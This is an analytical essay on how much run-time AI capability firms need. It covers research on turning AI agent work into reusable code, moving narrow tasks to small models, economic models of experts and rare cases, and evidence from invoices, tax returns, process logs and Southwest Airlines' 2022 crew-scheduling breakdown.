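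*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at an Amazon warehouse. When a robot or conveyor sets off an alarm, the warehouse follows a written decision tree with 44 questions, such as whether an error rate has passed a threshold, and 19 possible actions, from sending an alert to shutting down equipment. Amazon's earlier AI agent wrote new code to answer each question every time an alarm went off. In the new system, a strong model writes the code for each question once.

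For each question, an agent first works through three past alarms using the warehouse's real data systems, and records which data it used and whether it reached the right answer. A strong model then writes a short program from this record and the manual's text. The system tests the program on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. If the program gets any wrong, the model works out why and rewrites it, up to three times.

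When a new alarm goes off, a smaller model works through the decision tree and calls these programs. If a program crashes, the agent writes new code for that question, as it did before. Another agent checks the logs for signs that a program has started giving wrong answers. If it finds any, the strong model writes a new version for staff to approve.

Kujanpää and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it got every case right in a separate test set. The strong model wrote a correct program 75.7% of the time from the manual alone, and 94.5% of the time with the records of real cases and repeated testing. The programs cut the typical response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the programs reduced the agent's error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one small model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another.

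The writer of a procedure also needs to see enough varied examples. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks in simulated phone apps, such as deleting all songs released before a certain year. An agent did each task about 15 times with different data, and the same model then turned the records into a procedure. When the model saw only one record of the song task, its procedure handled 2 of 10 new cases, because it could not tell which details would change. If the only example deletes songs released before 2021, for instance, the model can't tell that "before" might change too. With three records, the procedure handled all 10.

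With all the records, the procedures solved all 30 new cases, while the agent solved 29. A typical run cost 98 times less than using the agent and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. But every wording in the test had already appeared in the records, so the result shows that the procedures can handle new data but doesn't show whether they can handle new kinds of request.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also calculated when writing a procedure pays off. If a procedure costs *C* to build and *r* per case to run, and the agent costs *a* per case, the firm recovers its money after *C*/(*a* − *r*) cases. For the three chores, this took between 31 and 50 cases. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a break-even of about 17 cases on a simpler test. These numbers support Metacritic Capital's expectation that cheap programming will bring far more software, although they include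 only the cost of using the models, not of checking or maintaining the code.

Trooskens and colleagues also tried a task that code could not do alone, which was extracting key fields from 5,680 invoices in varied formats, many of them badly scanned. Code could control the sequence of steps, but a model had to read each invoice. The combination extracted 80% of the fields correctly, the same as a model working without a procedure. A firm that automated its invoices this way would still use some run-time intelligence on every one.

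### Small models for narrow tasks

A step that requires some understanding may still be simple enough for a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents waste large models on narrow, repetitive work. For example, an airline's agent might use a frontier model thousands of times a day to check whether a message is a complaint. The paper, published through the chip maker Nvidia, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

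They propose a method for moving this work to small models:

1. Record the agent's calls to its large model.
2. Remove private information and keep the useful examples, ideally 10,000 to 100,000 of them.
3. Group the calls into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Train it on the examples, possibly by having it imitate the large model.
6. Repeat the process as the work changes.

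The large model still does the tasks that the small ones can't. This is another way to store the intelligence used at design time, in a model's parameters instead of in code.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated, without testing the substitution, that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of their calls to language models. They also acknowledged that small models might not be cheaper in practice. A large AI company can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while the machines running a firm's own small model may sit idle for much of the day.

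Later work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gives firmer evidence that training can make up for size. In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a large model to invent practice tasks, play the customers and mark the results. On a test of airline customer service, this training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 14.5 to 40.5, close to the large model's 47.5, though the large model itself failed more than half the time. In an internal trial, Alibaba sends some requests to its small models when it predicts they can handle them.

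### A test in a house

In October 2026, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues tried this division of work in a running home-automation system (*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*). The software makes five kinds of call to a language model. Two classify the request, a third chooses which device to operate, and the other two plan longer automations and write code for them.

Kasnesis and colleagues gave the system 46 requests in a real installation. When a frontier model handled all five kinds of call, the system succeeded 40 times and the model's provider charged $2.47. When the frontier model handled only the planning and the code, and a local model did the rest, the system succeeded 39 times and the provider charged $0.70, 28% as much. Excluding three cases with faults unrelated to the models, both arrangements succeeded in 39 of 43, while local models alone succeeded in 35.

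The $0.70 leaves out the local machine and its electricity, so the true saving was smaller. The biggest saving came from choosing devices with a local model, which a model of moderate size could do well. In a larger set of 280 test cases, this task accounted for 81% of the spending on the frontier model because every request included a list of all the devices in the building. The local models struggled more with writing code, which accounted for much less of the spending.

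Smaller models made opposite mistakes when they had to take action. Kasnesis and colleagues included requests for devices that the building did not have, and one model acted on 87% of them. Across all the models, about three-quarters of the commands sent in response named a real device, so checking that the device existed would not have stopped them. Another model never operated anything, so it passed every test of refusing impossible requests but failed every test of carrying out possible ones.

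Frontier models made this kind of mistake too. Asked to turn on the lights whenever the living-room door opened, the frontier model turned on every light in the house, while the local model correctly replied that the door had no sensor.

Errors like these would never reach Metacritic Capital's superintelligence, because a model that turns on the wrong device won't request help, just as the refund software didn't in the orchestra example.

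Mistakes are also far easier to notice and fix in a house than in a bank. A homeowner can see the wrong light come on and switch it off, but a payment to the wrong account may look normal for weeks and be impossible to recover. Criminals would look for requests that a bank's small models mishandle and send them repeatedly.

The test was also too small to detect the error rates that matter to a bank. Even 46 successes in a row would have been compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, or 600,000 mistakes in ten million cases. One person judged all the results and knew which arrangement had produced them.

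### Fixed code at Microsoft and a Canadian bank

The closest real example of Metacritic Capital's picture comes from Microsoft's cloud network, which has tens of thousands of technical incidents a month. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent investigates any new kind of incident. After at least 10 successful runs, with the same actions in at least 90% of them, the system can turn the agent's work into a procedure with fixed steps, where a model only interprets information at certain points. After at least 50 more successes and human review, the procedure can become pure code.

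In eight months, pure code went from handling none of the runs to about 45% of them. About another 30% used fixed steps with some help from a model, and an agent still directed the remaining 25%. The AI cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled.

The change in how the system worked could explain all of the saving, though Malik had no comparison group and falling model prices could have produced some of it. Malik reports that an agent uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) per run, and a mostly fixed procedure uses 1,000 to 5,000. Using the midpoint of each range, the average falls from 30,000 tokens per run to 8,400, or by 72%.

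This is good evidence that procedures can take over much of an agent's work without people writing them. The evidence that they can take over nearly all of it is weaker, because more than half the runs still used a model after eight months. Network equipment also tends to fail in recurring ways, and Malik expects smaller savings where most problems are new.

A bank may want procedures even if they save no money. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, in which code decides the order of the steps and a model makes the judgement at each one. The model sees only the part of the bank's policy that applies to that step. On 50 artificial cases of customers disputing transactions, one inexpensive model got 24% of the cases right three times in a row when it managed the whole process itself, and 90% when code set the order.

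Yet the more structured system usually cost more to run, partly because it needed extra steps and retries. Luo and colleagues thought the reliability was worth the extra cost. But they tested only inexpensive models, and suggested that the full policy might be too much for those models to use effectively. A frontier model might need less help, so better models could weaken this reason for having procedures too.

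### Falling model prices

Metacritic Capital's firm saves money by using expensive intelligence sparingly, so the saving depends on intelligence staying expensive. Suppose a firm handles ten million cases a year and a frontier model costs $1 per case, or $10 million in total. If code handles 95% of the cases at negligible cost, the bill falls by $9.5 million to $0.5 million.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less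 behind the frontier.

The cheaper a model becomes, the less a firm saves by replacing it with code. After a 13-fold fall in price, the model in the example would cost about $0.77 million for all ten million cases, and using code for 95% of them would save only $0.73 million. If writing and maintaining the code costs $1 million a year, the firm would do better to use the model for every case.

But this assumes that the code still costs as much as before. If AI writes and maintains it, that cost should fall too. Dividing *C*, *a* and *r* by 13 in the break-even formula doesn't change the result, so a procedure that paid off after 50 cases would still do so. In the example, the $1 million would fall to about $77,000, and the code would still save the firm some $650,000 a year. Falling prices therefore favour direct use of models mainly where code has costs that don't fall with them, such as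 staff review or regulatory approval. A fully automated firm would have fewer such costs than today's firms.

The saving would still have become small for a firm of that size, and the firm might prefer to spend it on a model that could notice unusual requests. The airline lost money when it paid 50 cents per reading to search every request for the one orchestra in ten thousand. After a 13-fold fall in price, each reading would cost under 4 cents and bring in 20 cents on average.

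These estimates describe the price of a fixed level of ability. If a firm always switched to the newest and most capable model, its bill could fall much more slowly, or not at all.

### What the writer has to know

In Amazon's tests, using a more capable model to write the programs helped only up to a point. Of the several models Kujanpää and colleagues tried, they chose GLM-4.7, an open model that wrote a fully correct program 94.5% of the time. Weaker models managed 81.1% and 65.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6, a more powerful Anthropic model, did no better than GLM-4.7.

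The remaining errors came mostly from the instructions. Four of the 44 questions caused almost all of them. For one question, the manual was unclear about which period to average over. For the other three, neither the manual nor the examples covered certain unusual values, such as missing data. When Kujanpää and colleagues clarified the manual and added examples, the success rate rose to 99.9%.

They regard clarifying the manual as a job for people, because it depends on what its writers wanted. In a fully automated firm, an AI would have to decide. Suppose an airline's rule promises a refund for a delay of more than three hours but does not specify whether the delay is measured at departure or arrival. The answer depends on the law, the cost of each option, what passengers will consider fair and what other airlines do, so a programmer can't find it in the flight records.

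An AI that writes a firm's procedures needs deep knowledge of programming to code the rules and broad knowledge of the business to decide what they should be. To write all of an airline's procedures, it would need to understand refunds, crew rest, fuel contracts and everything else the airline does. Several specialised models could share this work, but something would have to check that their rules fit together. The experiments so far have avoided most of this difficulty because people had already chosen the tasks and had usually decided what counted as a right answer.

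### Keeping procedures up to date

How long a procedure keeps working may matter more than what it costs to write. These experiments show why procedures stop working, but none measured how often a firm would have to rewrite them. Luo and colleagues list the effort of writing and updating procedures among the things they have yet to measure.

Some failures are obvious. At Microsoft, a firmware update changed the format of a device's output, so a procedure that had become pure code could no longer parse it. The system went back to using a model to interpret the output, then returned to pure code after a series of successful runs.

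Other failures leave the software running but make its results wrong. One of Amazon's data sources switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A program that checks whether a figure is above 50 would then return "no" every time. The monitoring agent detected the change because the values had shifted so much.

Changes in the law may leave no trace in a firm's data. If a new law required refunds for delays of two hours instead of three, the airline's software would keep refusing passengers delayed by two and a half, and these refusals would look the same as earlier ones. The airline would learn of the change only if something read the law and worked out which procedures it affected. Similarly, if rivals started to offer more generous refunds, the software would still work as intended while the airline lost customers. Keeping procedures up to date therefore requires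 a person or system that follows events outside the firm and understands what they mean for it.

Even long-lived procedures would need steady revision. If an airline had 10,000 procedures and each lasted a year on average, it would have to revise about 27 a day. With 100 times as much software, as Metacritic Capital expects, it might have to revise 2,700 a day. Weaker models could probably make most of these repairs, but the firm would still be using its design-time intelligence continuously.

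The cost of rewriting a procedure would matter little if the firm uses it often. If a rewrite pays for itself after 50 cases, a procedure that handles 1,000 cases a day recovers the cost in just over an hour. A procedure that handles one case a week takes almost a year, and by then the fares or the law may have changed again. For rare requests, it could be cheaper to have a capable model handle each one as it arrives, even if writing code costs very little.

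## How many special cases there are and how hard they are

If an airline leaves its rare requests to a capable AI, the amount of capable AI it needs depends on how often they arrive and how much thought each takes. Economists have studied the same problem for human experts, whose time is expensive and who can't be copied.

### Workers and experts

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, asked how a firm should divide knowledge among its staff when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. The solution was a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

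A simple version of the model gives the number of workers that one expert can support. Suppose workers pass on a share *s* of their cases, and each of these takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a case. One expert can then support

1/(*h* × *s*)

workers. If a worker spends ten minutes on each case and the expert needs two minutes to advise on one, *h* is 0.2. The expert can support 100 workers if they pass on 5% of their cases, and 500 if they pass on 1%.

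This fits Metacritic Capital's picture well, but a firm that rarely uses the superintelligence could still spend a lot on it. Suppose an hour of the superintelligence costs 100 times as much as an hour of the small model that does the ordinary work, and the superintelligence spends a fifth as long on each case. If the small model passes on 5% of cases, the firm spends as much on the superintelligence as on all the ordinary work. At 1%, it spends a fifth as much.

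The ratio of experts to workers also means less when the workers are software. A program might settle an ordinary refund in a hundredth of a second, while a superintelligence takes ten seconds to settle an unusual one. That makes *h* equal to 1,000, so if 1% of requests are unusual, the firm needs ten copies of the superintelligence for every copy of the program. But one copy of the program could settle more than eight million requests a day, so few firms would need more than one copy of it or more than ten of the superintelligence.

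*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI to Garicano's model. In this version, all AI systems have the same amount of knowledge, and firms can use them as workers or experts.

If the AI knows about as much as human workers did before it arrived, the best human experts switch to supporting AI workers. The remaining human workers have to ask less knowledgeable people for help, and firms become smaller and less productive. If the AI knows as much as the experts did, the least knowledgeable workers ask it for help instead. The weakest experts return to routine work, and firms become larger and more productive.

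Metacritic Capital's firm can't exist in this model. No firm uses AI as both worker and expert, because the expert would know only what the worker already knew. A fully automated firm therefore has a single layer, in which the AI solves the problems it can and abandons the others. Ide and Talamàs include only one AI because firms would have little use for a weaker system that needed just as much computing power. A hierarchy of machines makes sense only if the lower machine is much cheaper to run. At present it is, if the Nvidia paper was right that small models cost 10 to 30 times less.

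### What ordinary cases gain from intelligence

Workers in Garicano's model either solve a problem or fail. At an airline, many answers are roughly right, but a cleverer employee would have given better ones. The model in *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) allows for such answers.

They place questions along a line and assume that the firm knows the exact answer to one of them. Nearby questions have similar answers, and uncertainty about an answer grows with the question's distance *d* from the known one. A routine worker guesses by adapting the known answer. A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, which takes more effort the further away the question is. They took the idea from a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was given a puzzle with a well-known shortcut and solved it instantly by summing an infinite series instead.

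The value of each worker's answer is:

- routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*, or zero if *d* is greater than *q*
- genius: 1 − η*d*²

Here *q* reflects how much imprecision the firm can tolerate, and η reflects how hard it is for a genius to work out something new. At an airline, the known answer might be the refund for a flight delayed by more than three hours. The case of a passenger delayed by two hours and fifty minutes is close to that answer, while the youth orchestra's case is far from it.

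Suppose *q* is 0.4 and η is 1. The table uses invented figures for a firm in which 95% of cases are ordinary and lie close to the known answer, while the other 5% are special and lie at the limit of what a routine worker can do.

| | Ordinary cases | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 95% | 5% |
| Distance from the known answer | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Value of a routine worker's answer | 0.875 | 0 |
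| Value of a genius's answer | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| Gain from using a genius | 0.123 | 0.84 |
| Contribution to the average gain | 0.116 | 0.042 |

Using geniuses for everything adds an average of about 0.158 per case. A genius adds almost seven times as much on a special case as on an ordinary one, but ordinary cases are so common that they account for about 73% of the total gain.

The result is sensitive to how well the firm already handles its ordinary cases. If they lie at a distance of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the gain on each falls to about 0.025, and the special cases account for 64% of the total gain. Metacritic Capital's argument therefore requires both that special cases are rare and that the software handles ordinary ones almost perfectly.

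The price of a genius matters too. If a perfect answer is worth $1 to the firm, using a genius instead of a routine worker is worth 12 cents on an ordinary case in the table and 84 cents on a special one. A genius that costs 50 cents more per case than a routine worker should therefore handle only the special cases, as Metacritic Capital describes. One that costs 5 cents more should handle every case, unless the ordinary cases lie at 0.01, when it should again handle only the special ones.

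Agrawal and colleagues see these two arrangements as stages. When AI geniuses first arrive, managers leave routine work with the routine workers and give the AI only the questions those workers were not handling. Later, managers give the AI the routine work as well, provided that η for the AI is no more than 1/*q*² (6.25 in this example). By this reasoning, a firm that uses superintelligence only for the questions its routine workers don't handle has not finished adjusting. But the model assumes that the supply of AI geniuses is unlimited and that the only burden of using one is the effort of working out the answer, which biases its results towards using them for everything.

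The model also leaves out the main advantage of procedures, which is that a firm can keep and reuse what a genius works out. In the model, that new knowledge answers one question and then disappears. In a real firm, once the analyst has added the line about cellos to the refund rule, the next orchestra's request is very close to a known answer. If a superintelligence rewrote an airline's procedures so well that ordinary cases moved from 0.05 to 0.01, it would remove about 80% of what a genius could add to each of them at run time.

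### A hundred times more rules

The number of rules a firm needs depends on how quickly the frequency of cases falls from the most common kinds to the rarest. Suppose a firm receives a million different kinds of case, each rule handles one kind, and the firm writes rules for the most common kinds first.

The table compares two invented patterns. In the flatter one, frequency falls as 1/rank, so the second and third most common kinds occur half and a third as often as the first. In the steeper one, frequency falls as 1/rank², so they occur a quarter and a ninth as often.

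| Number of rules | Cases covered, flatter pattern | Cases covered, steeper pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | more than 99.99% |

In the flatter pattern, each tenfold increase in rules covers another 16% of all cases. Expanding a firm's software from 1,000 rules to 100,000 therefore reduces the share of cases without a rule only from 48% to 16%. In the steeper pattern, the first 1,000 rules cover all but about one case in 1,600, so the remaining rules handle almost no cases.

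Metacritic Capital predicted both a hundredfold increase in software and very few remaining special cases. These predictions are less compatible than they seem. In the earlier example, a rule that cost $10,000 to write paid for itself after 500 cases, and a rule that cost $100 paid for itself after five. Suppose the firm has ten million cases a year and writes every rule that pays for itself within a year.

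In the flatter pattern, the fall in cost increases the number of worthwhile rules a hundredfold, from about 1,400 to 139,000, but one case in seven still has no rule. In the steeper pattern, almost every case ends up with a rule, but the number of worthwhile rules grows only tenfold, from about 110 to 1,100. If AI leads firms to write 100 times more software for special cases, that would be some evidence that their work has a long tail of rare cases.

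The assumption that each rule handles only one kind of case is too pessimistic. A rule about extra seats that become unusable covers cellos, harps and paintings, and a well-chosen principle might cover thousands of kinds of case. The list of kinds also changes over time, so treating it as fixed is too optimistic.

A firm can estimate how many kinds of case it has yet to see. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) borrows a method for this from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, which researchers use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *f*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

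If 10,000 requests to an airline included 400 kinds that appeared once and 100 that appeared twice, there would be at least 800 kinds still to come. A related estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind is the number of kinds that appeared once divided by the number of requests, or 4%. Both estimates, like Li and Zhao's, assume that the mix of requests stays the same.

### Invoices and tax returns

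Paying invoices is among the most routine office tasks, and most large companies have been automating it for years. For *AP in 2026*, Bartolini (2026) of the research firm Ardent Partners surveyed 194 managers. On average, 19.9% of their invoices were exceptions, meaning that something stopped the normal process, and only 38.3% went through without anyone handling them.

By subtraction, people still handled roughly 42% of all invoices even though those invoices were not exceptions. This supports Metacritic Capital's view that a lot of office work simply hasn't been automated yet. A company that automated all the non-exceptions would still have about one invoice in five left for people to handle.

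Most of that fifth is probably easy. According to Bartolini, the largest share of exceptions comes from coding errors, such as assigning a purchase to the wrong account. Others arise when an invoice doesn't match the order. Correcting these takes some knowledge of the business but little depth.

Some companies also have far fewer exceptions than others. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) reports that the previous year's survey found an average exception rate of 18.4%. The fifth of companies that processed invoices most cheaply and quickly had a rate 47% lower than the rest. If the average weights companies equally, the rates were about 11% for the top fifth and 20% for the others, so better procedures could eliminate perhaps half of a typical company's exceptions.

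These are managers' own answers, and a company that sells payment software paid for the 2026 survey. The average rose slightly between the two years, although 58% of organisations in the later survey were using or testing AI in this work. The rise is weak evidence of a real change because the two surveys may have covered different companies.

Tax returns give a larger sample, and official forms make them more uniform than invoices. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent watchdog inside the American tax agency, reported that the agency processed nearly 139 million individual returns in the 2026 filing season. The agency suspended more than 14 million, or about one in ten, during processing, according to The Center Square, a news service.

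The rate was similar in 2025. The agency had received 140.6 million returns by mid-April, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). It suspended over 13 million returns during the season, including more than 2.1 million flagged by identity theft filters, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*.

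The agency may have a procedure for a suspended return, such as writing to the taxpayer to confirm their identity, so the return isn't necessarily a special case in the strict sense. The same is true of an invoice with the wrong price. Both rates therefore include many cases that a second procedure could settle. But they leave out every case that the software handled wrongly and didn't flag, so the true number of special cases could be higher or lower.

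Long delays also don't prove that the suspended returns were difficult. Victims of identity theft waited an average of nearly 20 months in 2026, and more than 500,000 of their cases were pending at the end of the season. Determining which of two people filed the genuine return may take investigation, but with so many cases pending, most of the wait could be the time before someone opens the file.

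### Purchase orders, fines and patients

Analysts can see how varied a firm's work is without relying on anyone's opinion of what counts as an exception. In process mining, they reconstruct the sequence of steps in each case from the firm's time-stamped software logs, and they call each distinct sequence a variant.

Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, analyzed 251,463 items that a multinational paint company ordered, mostly in 2018. The company had four official processes. The largest handled 220,810 items, which followed 8,591 different sequences of steps.

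Most of this variety was harmless. Porter and colleagues checked whether the company had ordered, received and paid for each item in an acceptable order and for matching amounts. Among completed purchases in the main process, 96.8% passed. A few rules about the order of events were enough to describe nearly all of the company's work, even though counting each variant as a special case would have given thousands of them.

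Services were much harder to fit into the rules, and only 43.7% of completed service purchases passed. A company can count tins of pigment as they arrive, but it can't as easily tell when it has received a month of consulting. But the analysts found fairly ordinary explanations, such as people confusing the unit price with the total price. They also suspected that the software was creating some receipts it should not have.

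Unusual purchases also tended to be expensive. Items that the company paid for in more than one step made up 2.7% of the total by number but 13% by value, so counting cases can make special ones look less important than they are.

Other kinds of work differ widely in how many variants they have. In *Navigating Process Mining* (2024), 150,370 traffic fines followed 231 variants, and the most common one accounted for 56,482 fines, or 38%. In *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026), by contrast, 1,754 hospital visits followed 884 variants. The ten most common covered 21.3% of visits, and the 519 most common covered 80%.

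With 231 variants, the most common would account for about 17% of fines if frequency were proportional to 1/rank and 61% if it were proportional to 1/rank², so the real fines fall between these two invented patterns. Emergency department visits are spread more evenly across variants than in either pattern. If they had followed the 1/rank pattern, about 200 variants would have covered 80% of visits.

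*Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) shows the same contrast, with 845 variants among 1,050 hospital cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and only 102 among 31,509 loan applications. Part of the difference comes from what the software records. The loan log has only ten types of event, and a decision that took a banker an hour of thought could appear as one line. In a hospital, a nurse who checks a patient's pulse three times instead of twice creates a new variant, even though the problem is the same.

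An airline or a bank does both sorts of work, so a single rate of special cases for the whole firm would be misleading. Looking at each kind of work separately, starting with the kinds that vary most, would better show how much intelligence the firm needs.

### Recognising a special case

In Garicano's model, workers know when a problem is beyond them. In *Genius on Demand*, a manager knows how far each question is from the known answer before deciding who should get it. Neither assumption held for the orchestra's refund request.

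Suppose a firm adds a detector that catches 90% of special cases but also flags 2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of cases are special, the detector sends 2.88% of all cases to the expert, and more than two-thirds of those are ordinary. With *h* at 0.2, an expert who could have supported 500 workers can support only about 174. The detector also misses one special case in every 1,000 requests, which leads to 100 mistakes a day at 100,000 requests a day.

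Even if there were no special cases, this detector would still send 2% of the firm's work to the expert. The superintelligence's workload may therefore depend more on how well a cheaper system recognises special cases than on how many there are. Recognising them can take broad knowledge, as it did in the orchestra's case.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add part of this problem to the knowledge hierarchy model. In their version, AI sometimes gives confident wrong answers that only someone who knows the subject can spot, so the firm has to pay people to check its work. As AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. When AI does the workers' tasks, for example, it initially reduces the number of workers a firm needs but hardly reduces the demand for experts. Later, the firm hires workers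 who know more and refer fewer problems to experts.

This is a theoretical result about firms that still have human staff. In an automated firm, another AI would do the checking, and it could be cheap enough to check everything. But the second AI wouldn't be much use unless it made different mistakes from the first.

Older software that follows rules can also make mistakes that are hard to see. The refund program made one, and the paint company's software may have been recording false receipts for services. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with generative AI when they say that such software either gives a correct answer or fails in a way that everyone can see.

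Porter and colleagues also noticed in the paint company's records that, for one large supplier, staff sometimes cancelled an invoice more than 120 days after paying it, then entered a new invoice and paid that within minutes. They suspected a harmless correction to the price or quantity. But the system recorded no reason, so even a superintelligence reading the log would have had to ask someone whether it was a correction, a mistake or a fraud.

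### Cases that arrive together

The formula for how many workers an expert can support uses averages, so it is a poor guide to a bad day. Suppose an airline gets 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them special, and its experts can handle 1,200 special cases a day, which is normally more than enough. Then a storm makes 30% of one day's requests special. The experts end that day with a backlog of 28,800 cases. After that, they can clear only 200 more cases a day than arrive, so they need almost five months to catch up.

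An automated airline would handle a large number of separate problems much more easily than an airline that relied on human experts, because it could run more copies of its AI for a few hours. It could do this only if it had enough computing power and its rivals were not trying to rent the same machines.

Special cases that arrive together sometimes have the same solution. If a court ruled that airlines owed refunds for a certain kind of delay, 30,000 requests might become special cases at once, but one change to the refund procedure would settle them all.

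In a storm, special cases compete for the same seats and crews, as they did in Southwest's breakdown. If a stranded passenger gets the last seat to Denver, a pilot who has to fly the next aircraft from there can't take it. An overseer that handled requests one at a time could answer each one sensibly and still leave an aircraft without a crew. Requests that would each have needed only common sense become one problem that requires deep reasoning. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten crews to ten aircraft, and the best choice depends on where everyone has to be the next morning. Good planning software doesn't have to examine every combination, but it does need to know where the crews and aircraft are.

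## What airlines show

In December 2022, Southwest lost track of many of its crews. It cancelled more than 16,700 flights over the Christmas holiday, disrupting travel for about two million people. Meanwhile, more than a thousand of its pilots a day were flying as passengers. Metacritic Capital chose Southwest as an example of a firm that needs little intelligence, so it matters which capability the airline lacked that week.

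### Southwest's breakdown

Winter Storm Elliott reached Denver on 21 December. In his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer said the cold and wind were worse than forecast (Watterson, 2023). Crews could not de-ice aircraft fast enough, and the cold affected jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. Southwest cancelled almost every flight at Denver, its largest station, from the evening of 21 December until the morning of 23 December. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second largest, from midday on 22 December until the end of the next day.

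A quarter of Southwest's flight crews start and finish their trips at those two airports, and a trip usually lasts three days. If a crew can't leave Denver on Thursday, its flights on Friday and Saturday also lack a crew, perhaps in cities with clear skies.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure, so that schedulers can plan around the gaps. As the storm moved east, the airline cancelled more and more flights at short notice. Murray (2023), president of the Southwest pilots' union, testified at the same hearing that schedulers had already planned the next day when these cancellations arrived, and had to start over.

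By 24 December the schedulers could not keep up, and they told the dispatchers to stop sending queries. Crews phoned in to report where they were and spent hours on hold. The hotel desk fell behind too, so some crews had nowhere to rest before their next flight. Outdated records led to bad assignments, which led to more calls, which kept the records out of date.

On 26 December, Southwest stopped trying to repair the schedule. It cut flights from a holiday peak of about 4,000 a day to about 1,500 while it moved crews and aircraft back into position, according to its own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). It resumed the full schedule on 30 December.

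Southwest Airlines (2023) put the cost at about $800 million before tax in that quarter, roughly half in lost revenue and half in extra spending, mostly on compensating passengers. It expected to lose another $300 million to $350 million of revenue early in 2023 as bookings slowed.

### Crew recovery

Crew recovery means finding new assignments for crews after a disruption. Each Southwest flight needs a captain, a first officer and three or four flight attendants, all at the right airport. Federal rules limit a pilot on an ordinary two-pilot flight to 8 or 9 hours of flying and 9 to 14 hours on duty. The duty limit depends on the starting time and the number of flights. Pilots must also have 10 hours' rest beforehand. The airline has to follow its union contracts too, and it wants crews to finish near home.

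Planners usually treat this as an optimisation problem. For each crew *k*, the software lists every sequence of flights *p* that the crew could legally work. It sets *x*(*k*, *p*) to 1 if the crew gets that sequence and 0 if not, and *u*(*f*) to 1 if the airline cancels flight *f*. It then looks for the values that minimise

Σ *c*(*k*, *p*) × *x*(*k*, *p*) + Σ *g*(*f*) × *u*(*f*)

Here *c* is the cost of giving a crew a sequence and *g* is the cost of cancelling a flight. Each crew must get exactly one sequence, even if it is only resting or travelling home, and each flight must either have one crew or be cancelled.

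The problem grows quickly. If a crew has five choices for each of its next four flights, it has 625 possible sequences, so 5,000 crews have about three million between them. Like monthly crew rostering, this problem takes depth but little breadth, and software is far better at it than people.

But the software can list the legal sequences only if it has accurate records of where each crew member is and how long they have been on duty. If the records place a captain in Denver when she is in Baltimore, the software will assign her a flight she can't work. Suppose a flight needs six people and each person's record has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all six records will be right about 74% of the time. If each record has an 80% chance of being right, that falls to 26%. Real crews often travel together, so their records are often wrong at the same time, and the chance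 that all six are right would be higher than these figures.

Records can fall behind even when everyone is working as fast as possible. If schedulers can enter 300 changes an hour and the storm causes 400, after 12 hours they have entered 3,600 changes and 1,200 are still waiting. The storm had caused the first 3,600 by the ninth hour, so the solver is working from records that are three hours out of date. Murray quotes Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, who said the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

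Southwest also used separate programs to plan its aircraft and its crews. According to Murray, the program for aircraft and passengers took little account of crews, so it could send an aircraft to an airport where nobody was available to fly it. The crew program planned pilots and flight attendants separately, and its plans could contradict the first program's. The union counted 517 flights that Southwest operated without passengers to reposition aircraft and crews, many on routes where it had cancelled the regular flight.

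### Phone calls and refunds

Passengers had trouble reaching Southwest too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) describes busy signals, garbled calls and average waits of more than two hours. At one point the hold music stopped, and Southwest had to drop thousands of calls to restart it.

The refunds are a closer test of Metacritic Capital's argument, because Southwest automated them during the crisis. It built a website that asked for a passenger's name and booking code. Most people got their money quickly. But if someone typed a zero instead of the letter O, the site rejected the request without showing an error message. The site hadn't asked for contact details, so Southwest couldn't tell the passenger either. Thousands of people whose requests had failed thought their refunds were on the way.

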